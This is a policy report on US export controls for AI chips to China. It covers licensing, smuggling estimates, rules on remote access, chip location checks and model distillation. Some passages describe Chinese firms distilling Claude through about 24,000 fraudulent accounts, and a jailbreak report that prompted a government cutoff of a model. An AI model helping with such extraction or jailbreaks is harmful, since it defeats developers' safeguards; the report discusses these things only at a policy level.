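Limits on finished chips would matter much less if China could make equally good ones. The 2022 rule therefore also restricted chipmaking machines, and any American goods that an exporter knows are for a Chinese factory making advanced chips. Americans need a licence to help such a factory even when they supply no American goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised these limits at the same time as the chip formula.

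Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most important chipmaking machines, the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the smallest circuits. The first Trump administration urged the Netherlands to withhold them from China. Chhabra of Anthropic told the Senate that without them China struggles to make chips of the 7-nanometre generation or better in large numbers.

The foreign direct product rule extends American law to chips made abroad. Suppose a Chinese company designs a chip that scores 6,000 and asks TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of Nvidia's chips, to manufacture it. The designers used American software and the factory uses American machines. US law treats the finished chip as a direct product of that technology, so TSMC needs an American licence to send it to China, even though neither company is American. The Chinese company also needs a licence to send TSMC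 the design.

This power is limited in practice because factories can't calculate a chip's score from its design file and rely mainly on what their customers tell them, according to CSET. Since 2023, factories have had to investigate any design that has more than 50 billion transistors and uses high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips.

The 2023 revision also extended the limits to 43 more countries and to the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. Tencent's German subsidiary would need a licence to buy an H100. It could still rent one from a cloud company, and the US government did not move to close that gap until November 2026.

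### Bans and reversals

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers for buying AI chips. Eighteen allies and partners could buy them almost freely, most other countries had quotas, and China remained barred. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July 2026 that the rule wasn't "worth replacing", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Gulf states now get chips under separate arrangements.

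Policy on China changed even faster. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip with similar memory or link speeds, which the score did not include. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August Trump announced that the government would take 15% of the revenue from these sales. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible back doors and discouraged companies from buying the H20.

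On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and announced that China could buy the H200, which scores 6.7 times as high as the H20 he had blocked eight months earlier. The US government would take 25%, according to JD Supra. The chips were to pass through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect its share as a tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

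Matt Pottinger, who had written with Amodei in favour of a democratic lead in AI, told a House committee that selling Nvidia H200 chips to China would "supercharge" the country's military modernisation (The Star, *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*, 2026). A week later the committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict such exports (Roll Call, 2026).

### What a licence now requires

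The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, sets the current terms. The bureau now reviews applications case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse, if the chip scores below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, as does AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900. The bureau still presumes that it will refuse applications for other controlled chips, including Nvidia's newer B200, which scores about 36,000.

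The terms also prevent Nvidia from designing another chip to fit the limit. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. For each model, a company may ship to China no more than half the total processing power it has shipped to American customers, so a chip made only for China would have a quota of zero.

Sales to China must also not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment before it leaves the country. The exporter must confirm that no military or weapons programme will use the chips, including through remote access, and must describe the buyer's security and how the buyer checks its own customers.

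The bureau can verify the laboratory test because it takes place in the United States. It is much less able to check what happens in a Chinese data centre, where it relies largely on information from the exporter and the buyer. The condition on rented chips looks especially hard to enforce. If a buyer rents out its chips, the exporter must verify that the buyer's customers won't transfer the parameters of models they train on those chips to users not disclosed in the licence application, unless the bureau agrees. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese developer from publishing the weights of a model it trained on rented H200s.

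### Large approvals, small deliveries

By 11 May 2026 the bureau had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million the two chipmakers had asked to sell. These figures come from a House committee report described in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so the approved chips would have at least ten times the capacity that Cottier and Bye estimate for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest.

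The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. The ban on military use is narrow enough that this label doesn't automatically make a company a "military end user" under the export rules. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

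Few of the chips reached China at first. The committee's records marked the approvals "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips* (2026). *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that an American official testified in February that Nvidia had sold none. In July, Kessler said that "very few" had shipped.

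Beijing was part of the reason. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent arrived only in August, under China's own import licences, and that the companies had to keep outside mainland China most of the chips the US allowed them to buy.

Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China then rose to $2.4 billion in its latest quarter before it stopped shipping them in November (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. Nvidia also left China out of its next sales forecast. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that older Nvidia chips needed no further limits. The licensing rule remains in force,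 so the halt was Nvidia's decision and the company could reverse it.

### Whether the controls slowed China

Chinese developers have said that a shortage of chips holds them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Companies that want chips have a reason to complain, but DeepSeek also attributed its V3.2 model's narrower knowledge of the world to having used less computing power in training, in a technical report in December 2025. According to Chhabra's testimony, Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China lacked "key core technologies" and had to "face up to the gap".

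Estimates of Chinese production also point to a severe shortage, though they differ widely. Chhabra said that the best American chips were about four times as capable as China's and that American companies probably made around a hundred times as many. Those figures would put China's output of computing power well below 1% of America's. Somala and Bye put Huawei's output alone at about 4% of Nvidia's.

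It is harder to show that the shortage has made Chinese models worse. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was only about half as far behind the frontier as the best American open-weight model, whose makers could legally buy any chip they could afford. A model's quality depends on more than compute, and smuggling, rented chips and distillation have made up for some of the shortage.

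The controls could have had a large effect even if China lags only slightly. Chhabra asked where the competition would stand without them. Nobody can observe that, but China might have been level or ahead. The controls were also weaker in practice than they looked, since Chinese companies could buy the H800 until late 2023 and the H20 until April 2025, and had stockpiles of both. In addition, the quality of the best model is a poor measure of how many people a company can serve or how many experiments it can run, both of which depend heavily on chips.

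Supporters of the controls would have to show that the lag grows when chips are scarce and shrinks when they are plentiful. The H200 sales of 2026 could test this. If Chinese models catch up noticeably in 2027, after the autumn's deliveries, and better training methods don't explain the change, that would suggest that withholding chips had mattered. However, 80,000 chips may be too few to have a visible effect.

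### The self-sufficiency objection

Critics warned from the start that the controls would help China's chip industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) summarises comments on the 2022 rule, including a warning, passed on by a member of Congress, that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. The bureau replied that it shared the concern about controls that put American companies at a disadvantage. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which would profit from the sales, has made the argument most persistently. In April 2026 he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country".

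DeepSeek provides some evidence for this view. In December 2026, it said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. DeepSeek has also published the software for this, which makes it easier for other companies to switch to Huawei's chips. Answering users is less demanding than training a frontier model, so this doesn't show that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's for training. But moving user traffic to Huawei's chips frees Nvidia chips for training.

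Controls can still reduce China's total compute even if they help Huawei. If Nvidia's annual output is 100 units, Huawei's is about 4. In 2023 Nvidia reported that China and the other restricted countries had provided 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue, so this rough calculation assumes that China would buy 20 units without the controls. Even if the controls were responsible for every chip Huawei makes, China would have lost 20 units and gained 4. If it still obtained 10 of the 20 through licences, smuggling and rented computing, the loss would be 10, which is still more than the gain. The calculation leaves out smaller Chinese chipmakers, but they would have to make more than Huawei does to change the result.

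The objection is therefore stronger as a claim about the future. Sales lost to Huawei pay for its research and give its engineers experience, which could bring forward the day when China no longer needs American chips and the United States has nothing left to withhold. Critics would have to show that Chinese production is growing faster than it would have without the controls, and that it is catching up with Nvidia's. In the estimate that Anthropic cites, Huawei's output instead halves relative to Nvidia's in 2027. The limits on chips have made Chinese companies want more Huawei chips, but the limits on machines make it hard for Huawei to produce them.

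Chhabra, like FDD, thinks that selling chips would not weaken China's drive for self-sufficiency, because China has invested in its own chips for more than a decade, since well before the 2022 controls. In his view, American chips would give China "breathing room" to fill the gaps in its own industry before crowding out foreign competitors, as he thinks it did with 5G telephone networks. China's response to the H200 fits this argument. When the United States offered the chip, Beijing used import licences to limit how many Chinese companies could bring in, and domestic chips took much of the market. But Beijing also had a new reason not to depend on an American supplier, because Washington had banned the H20 and allowed it again within about three months. The evidence so far doesn't show whether China would have followed the same policy without the controls or whether they made it more urgent.

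### What the controls cost in goodwill

Critics, including Ding, also say that the controls make agreement on AI safety less likely, and the Chinese response to Amodei gives them some support. Yet the controls haven't prevented every agreement. In November 2026, the same week that Washington cut off Chinese companies' remote access to the latest chips, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026). That promise required neither side to give up chips or slow down. Critics would need to identify a more demanding agreement that China refused because of the controls to make their case.

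Supporters who describe the controls as leverage also need to show a concession that China made to get chips. The Trump administration has been willing to bargain. AsiaOne reported that the administration held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, and a senior House Democrat complained that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip". But the January licence terms contain no conditions on AI safety. Exporters must make nine certifications about supply, security and military use, none of which requires a Chinese buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities.

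## Smuggled chips, rented computing and location checks

The American licence terms bind only companies that apply for a licence. Chinese developers have also obtained restricted chips from smugglers and rented them from data centres abroad, which US law generally allowed until November 2026. The United States sells these chips to most of the world, so it has to control what happens to them long after the sale.

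### Estimates of smuggling

Early forecasts of chip smuggling were too low. In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, expected that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried (CNAS 2023). It wrote that the number would ideally stay in the tens or hundreds, well below what one AI laboratory needs.

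CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, though the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The researchers started with cases reported by journalists and ran simulations to estimate how much smuggling had gone unnoticed. They also found 132 offers of restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but the researchers thought this data was probably unreliable.

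Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate so far of chip smuggling, covering the period up to the end of 2025. Because smugglers deal in several generations of chip, it counts in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would do the same amount of calculation. It combines two methods. The first starts with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists say left legitimate trade, then adjusts that figure down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for undetected smuggling. This gives a central estimate of 530,000. The second multiplies the likely number of sellers inside China by the likely volume each handles, which gives 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% chance that the true number lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

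Much of that range comes from uncertainty about how much smuggling investigators detect. Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China. The total would be about 190,000 if investigators had found 80% of all smuggling, 600,000 if they had found 25%, and 1.5 million if they had found 10%. Epoch AI uses 25% as its middle value, partly because of research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not closely resemble chip smuggling.

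| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk built its estimate on CNAS's, and Epoch AI used CNAS's method for the Chinese half of its own.

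Even so, smuggling has clearly been large. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled compute is about eight times the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. That is roughly a third of all China's AI compute at the end of 2025, but only about 3% of the world's. If both shares are right, China had about 9% of the world's AI compute with the smuggled chips and would have had about 6% without them. The controls failed to stop large-scale smuggling, but they still left China with far less compute than it would probably have bought in an open market.

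Tighter rules also make smuggling more profitable. After the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China in about three months. Washington can inspect licensed shipments, which is an argument for selling China more chips legally, but those sales could give China more compute than smuggling does. If exporters had delivered all of the almost 880,000 chips covered by licences granted by May 2026, China would have gained more compute than Epoch AI thinks it got from smuggling in two years.

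### Prosecutions and the enforcement budget

Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. In the larger one, US prosecutors charged several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through another company. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers the intermediary ordered ended up in China, including $510 million worth in April and May 2025.

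The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown publicly that the other 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

The remaining cases are much smaller. One ended in a plea deal over 1,776 H100s. Singapore arrested three people on suspicion of diverting servers worth $390 million, which shows that other governments sometimes help. But selling the chips inside China is legal, so American investigators have to catch a shipment before it arrives or trace it afterwards without help from the local police.

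The Bureau of Industry and Security has little money to stop chip smuggling. According to CNAS, its whole budget in mid-2025 was $191 million, of which about $55 million went on enforcing export controls. The White House asked Congress for $313 million. CNAS estimated that smugglers had probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases. It thought a larger budget would pay for itself, since several cases from 2024 could each have brought a penalty of more than $200 million.

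### What Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate

With so few investigators, the government depends heavily on sellers to check their customers. On 3 December 2026, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, the most important of those sellers. Huang had lost and regained his job in November, after reports about his private life, including an alleged relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of connections to Chinese intelligence. Huang testified that he didn't believe this and had given her no sensitive information about Nvidia.

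His testimony about the chips matters more for export controls. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the committee (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China. He also said that Nvidia had complied with the export rules and had never knowingly diverted chips.

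Both statements could be true. Nvidia sells to server makers, who sell to cloud companies and other buyers, and Huang attributed the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer". A company can follow the rules on each of its own sales, and its chips can still end up in China. If that is happening, punishing sellers who break the rules will not stop the smuggling, and the government needs a way to find out what happens further down the supply chain.

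Megaspeed shows how hard it can be for a seller to inspect the chips it has sold. The customer blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments there, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). New computers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months, and Huang said Nvidia "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's top lawyer then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Nvidia says it has found no proof of smuggling there, and both it and the Justice Department are still investigating.

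A seller also has a commercial reason not to look too closely at a customer like Megaspeed, which was buying billions of dollars' worth of chips. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the committee, asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). His committee is also questioning the overseers, and has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

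### Renting chips in another country

A Chinese company can train a model without owning the chips. It can rent them in Malaysia, send its data there over the internet and download the finished model. The estimates of smuggling leave out all this rented computing.

Export law was hard to apply to this arrangement because it mainly covers the movement of goods. An American exporter needs a licence to send an H100 to China, and so does a Malaysian company that owns one. But if the Malaysian company keeps the chip in its own building and rents it out, only data crosses a border. American rules barred some military uses and some customers on sanctions lists, but Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that they otherwise generally permitted Chinese companies to rent chips abroad.

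Janet Egan, a senior fellow at CNAS, and her co-author Lennart Heim have recommended that America rent chips to China instead of selling them. The owner of rented chips can cut off a customer who misuses them, which a seller cannot do once the chips are in China. But the customer keeps any model it has already trained, so cutting off the rental afterwards comes too late if the danger is a single very capable model.

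### The rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department moved to close this gap on 16 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect three days later, with comments open until 19 January. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence" because a presidential order replaced the term "artificial intelligence". Unusually for an export control, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

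The new rule still controls chips, but the licence requirement now also depends on who will use them remotely. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing to a company whose headquarters or parent company is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If a data centre bought its chips for other customers and later starts serving Chinese ones, its owner needs a licence at that point. The bureau will decide applications case by case.

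"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same score determines which chips need a licence. An H100 scores 15,832, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. The 2,048 chips on which DeepSeek trained V3 would have been well over it, but a start-up renting a few dozen chips is unaffected. Several data centres count as one if their operator links them to work as a unit.

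The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies can still send chips to their own data centres in these countries if the exporter reports the shipments. The bureau says it will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter export rules. Singapore, which helps test AI models in the international network of safety institutes, could therefore face penalties if it does not enforce the American rule strictly enough.

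Data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". That threat should work well against a growing cloud company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips, but much less well against a company that already has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the bureau's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal are contestable, so the threat may end up in court.

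Large data centres are easier to find than smuggled chips, because they use enormous amounts of electricity and have landlords, lenders and billing records. It will be harder to establish who the customer really is, since the rule depends on what exporters and data centres know about ownership. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos and products people see. A Chinese social media company may therefore rent thousands of chips to run one, and most of those chips could also train a language model. To enforce the exemption, somebody would have to check what the chips are used for as well as who is paying for them.

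Licensing could also improve safety. Because the bureau reviews each case, it could require a Chinese customer to test its models for dangerous abilities before renting more chips, a condition it did not attach to the H200. This rule would be easier to enforce on rented chips than on sold ones, because the data centre could withdraw access.

### Locating a chip by timing its answer

A chip that could prove its own location would spare inspectors from opening boxes. One way to do this relies on the speed of light:

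1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

The random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance, and the signature shows that the reply came from that particular chip, provided that nobody has extracted its key. The time then limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back:

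maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply that takes 10 milliseconds therefore comes from at most 1,000 kilometres away. The chip is usually much closer, because cables bend and network equipment adds delays, but these only make a chip look farther away than it is. Its owner cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so a chip in Beijing can't appear to be near Singapore. Even if part of the route used radio, which travels at about 300,000 kilometres per second, the chip could be at most 1,500 kilometres away.

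If the server is in Singapore, about 2,000 kilometres from the Chinese mainland, a 10-millisecond reply shows that the chip isn't there. The same reply to a server in Hanoi, less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, would prove very little, because the chip could be up to 1,000 kilometres away, a range that includes much of southern China. To rule out China, the reply would have to arrive in under two milliseconds, and ordinary network delays might take up most of that time. The method therefore needs servers close to the chips, particularly in China's neighbours.

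A fast reply is good evidence of where a chip is, but a slow or missing reply from one chip shows very little. The chip might be in China, on a congested network, broken, or still in its box. A regulator would have to decide how long a chip can go without replying before its owner has to explain. If 50,000 chips from one customer never replied, investigators would have a good reason to visit. CNAS recommends location checks partly because they would show how much smuggling there is and which exporters sold the missing chips.

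The check also can't show who is using a chip. An H100 in Malaysia would pass even if a company in Shanghai were renting it to train a model. Location checks are therefore useful against smuggling but do nothing about rented computing, which has to be tracked through customer records.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make such checks compulsory. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. On 3 December, Scott agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. His was the last approval the plan needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The defence bill before Congress contains language from all three, Hindustan Times reported on 9 December in *New defence bill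 pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026).

The committee's version is looser than the term "tracking law" suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that it gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department could choose timed signals, periodic inspections of the buyer's site, or statements from companies. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because owners who know when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. Megaspeed's boxes make this a reasonable worry. The requirement would apply to chips that companies export or move after it takes effect, so it would do little about those already in China.

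The industry disagrees about whether the checks would work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said to him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to the magazine's questions, so the only evidence for the remark is the account of Foster, who co-sponsors the bill.

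In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips in different data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in, Newsroom America reported. Nvidia wouldn't say whether the software could prevent smuggling. It can help an honest company find its own missing chips, but a customer who is selling chips to smugglers has no reason to use it. Still, Huang's claim that the supply chain is too complicated to follow is less convincing if the chips could transmit their location.

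### How the checks look from Beijing

China objected to location checks before the United States required any. In July 2025, two months after Congress received the bill, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in its H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' demands for tracking in exported chips and American experts' claims that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or kill switches.

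Beijing's concern is reasonable, though the summons may have been partly a pretext, since Beijing also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. Anyone who can locate every Nvidia chip can map China's data centres, including military ones. Chinese engineers would struggle to confirm that the code that signs a location reply does nothing else, and they have little reason to trust assurances from a company that has to obey American law. The United States would be unlikely to accept Huawei equipment that reported its location to Huawei.

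Washington could reduce this problem by requiring checks on chips sold to third countries, where the smuggling starts, but not on chips sold legally to China. The House committee's version covers exports to any foreign country. China's government has opposed the whole package, and in July 2026 it denounced the plan to put the three bills into the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

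Ding expected this kind of resistance to chips that send back information about their owners. A later agreement might overcome some of it if both governments could inspect the code and both had to comply with the location checks.

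## Access to AI models through bans, copying and open weights

Chip restrictions apply to physical objects that somebody has to ship. A finished AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and its owner can let people use it over the internet without handing over the file. While the owner keeps the weights on its own servers, it can refuse customers, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. Leading American developers keep the weights of their best models private, while Chinese developers publish many of theirs.

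### Bans by country and by owner

Anthropic's terms already barred customers in China, but Chinese companies bought access through subsidiaries in other countries. The Financial Times reported a growing number of these in Singapore, according to The Decoder. In response, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) barred any organisation controlled by companies from places such as China, wherever it operates, including any organisation more than 50% owned by such companies, directly or indirectly. A Singapore start-up with a 20% Chinese investor would normally keep its access.

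Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or help the intelligence services, regardless of what their staff want. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that no major American AI company had publicly blocked customers based on ownership before, and that the lost revenue could reach hundreds of millions of dollars. The Commerce Department used a similar test for rented chips 14 months later.

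A ban like this stops honest customers and makes it harder for a Chinese company to build a business openly on Anthropic's models. It does much less to stop someone who opens an account under a false name.

### Why distillation weakens a ban

Such accounts are valuable because of distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. The weaker model gains some of the stronger one's ability in the areas the developer asks about, for much less money than developing that ability from scratch. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

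A developer can train its own model on another model's answers without needing that model's weights. Anyone with an account can collect the answers and pass them on, and closing the account later doesn't remove what the developer's model has already learned.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary programmer could reach. Anthropic says it recognized the accounts because many of them sent near-identical requests about the same narrow skill.

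Anthropic also described how it identified the companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched data in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. These details are specific, but they come from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic competes with all three companies.

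### Washington's accusations and the replies

The US government soon made the same accusation. In April Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, wrote in a memo that foreign actors based mainly in China were copying American models on an industrial scale. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), he said in July that Moonshot might have run a covert distillation platform and trained models on advanced systems it was not authorised to obtain.

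On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in an advisory that listed the American models each company had targeted, The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported. The agencies estimated that the companies had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) since 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

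China's embassy had already called the April allegations baseless, Particle News reported. The commerce ministry responded to the September advisory by alleging "technological hegemony" and offering talks. Fortune (2026) pointed out the difficulty of separating theft from standard industry practice. Anthropic accepts distillation itself as a legitimate method, so its clearest complaint is that the companies broke its terms of service and used false accounts.

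Large-scale copying probably took place, as alleged, but how much it helped is much less certain. Anthropic wrote that China's rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but its figures count exchanges and don't measure how much the Chinese models improved. DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges.

Kratsios doubted that the copied abilities would last as American companies got better at blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If American companies cut off the copying and Chinese models then fall further behind, that would be evidence that distillation accounted for much of those models' ability.

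The dispute also affects safety cooperation, because a company that suspects Chinese developers of training on its models' answers will hesitate to let Chinese researchers test those models. But distillation takes far more requests than testing, so a company could let outside researchers test its models and cap the number of requests they make. One US government test of whether models refuse to help with hacking uses 30 requests, and even a thorough set of tests would need far fewer than the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot.

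### The withdrawal of June 2026

The US government can also cut off access to a model, and when it did so in June 2026, it hurt friendly countries. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), an executive order that month set out a voluntary review of up to 30 days for new frontier models and stated that it created no licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Claude Fable 5.

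The restriction applied to foreign nationals, including those living in America. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". An online service rarely knows its users' nationality. TensorFeed, an AI news site, concluded that Anthropic could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. Customers regained access on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

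A report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, apparently triggered the decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold and came after customers had started using the models. A government that learns of a serious weakness in a model that is good at hacking may have good reason to act within days. But nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model, and American criminals can use the same jailbreak just as effectively.

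The order had little effect on Chinese companies' legitimate access, since Anthropic had already barred them. It mainly affected Americans and customers in friendly countries, whom it did not exempt. For 19 days, it applied to companies in Germany or Japan that had built their work on Fable 5 just as it did to companies in Beijing.

Four days into the shutdown, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. A foreign company choosing a supplier that week could see that the US government might cut off an American model without notice, but that nobody could switch off a Chinese model the company had downloaded. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that American restrictions could help Chinese rivals sell their models abroad. By then OpenAI, under government pressure, had limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to organisations that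 officials had vetted.

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Unpublished rules are a particular problem for Amodei's coalition of democracies, because allies can't judge how dependable their access to American AI is without knowing what would end it.

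### Chinese models inside American companies

American companies also use Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China published a report on this use. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading online library of open models over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

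Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The software company Anysphere built the main model in its coding product, Cursor, on a Moonshot model, a fact that became public only after an independent developer discovered it. DoorDash told investigators it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models for which computing and running costs were at least $5,000 each.

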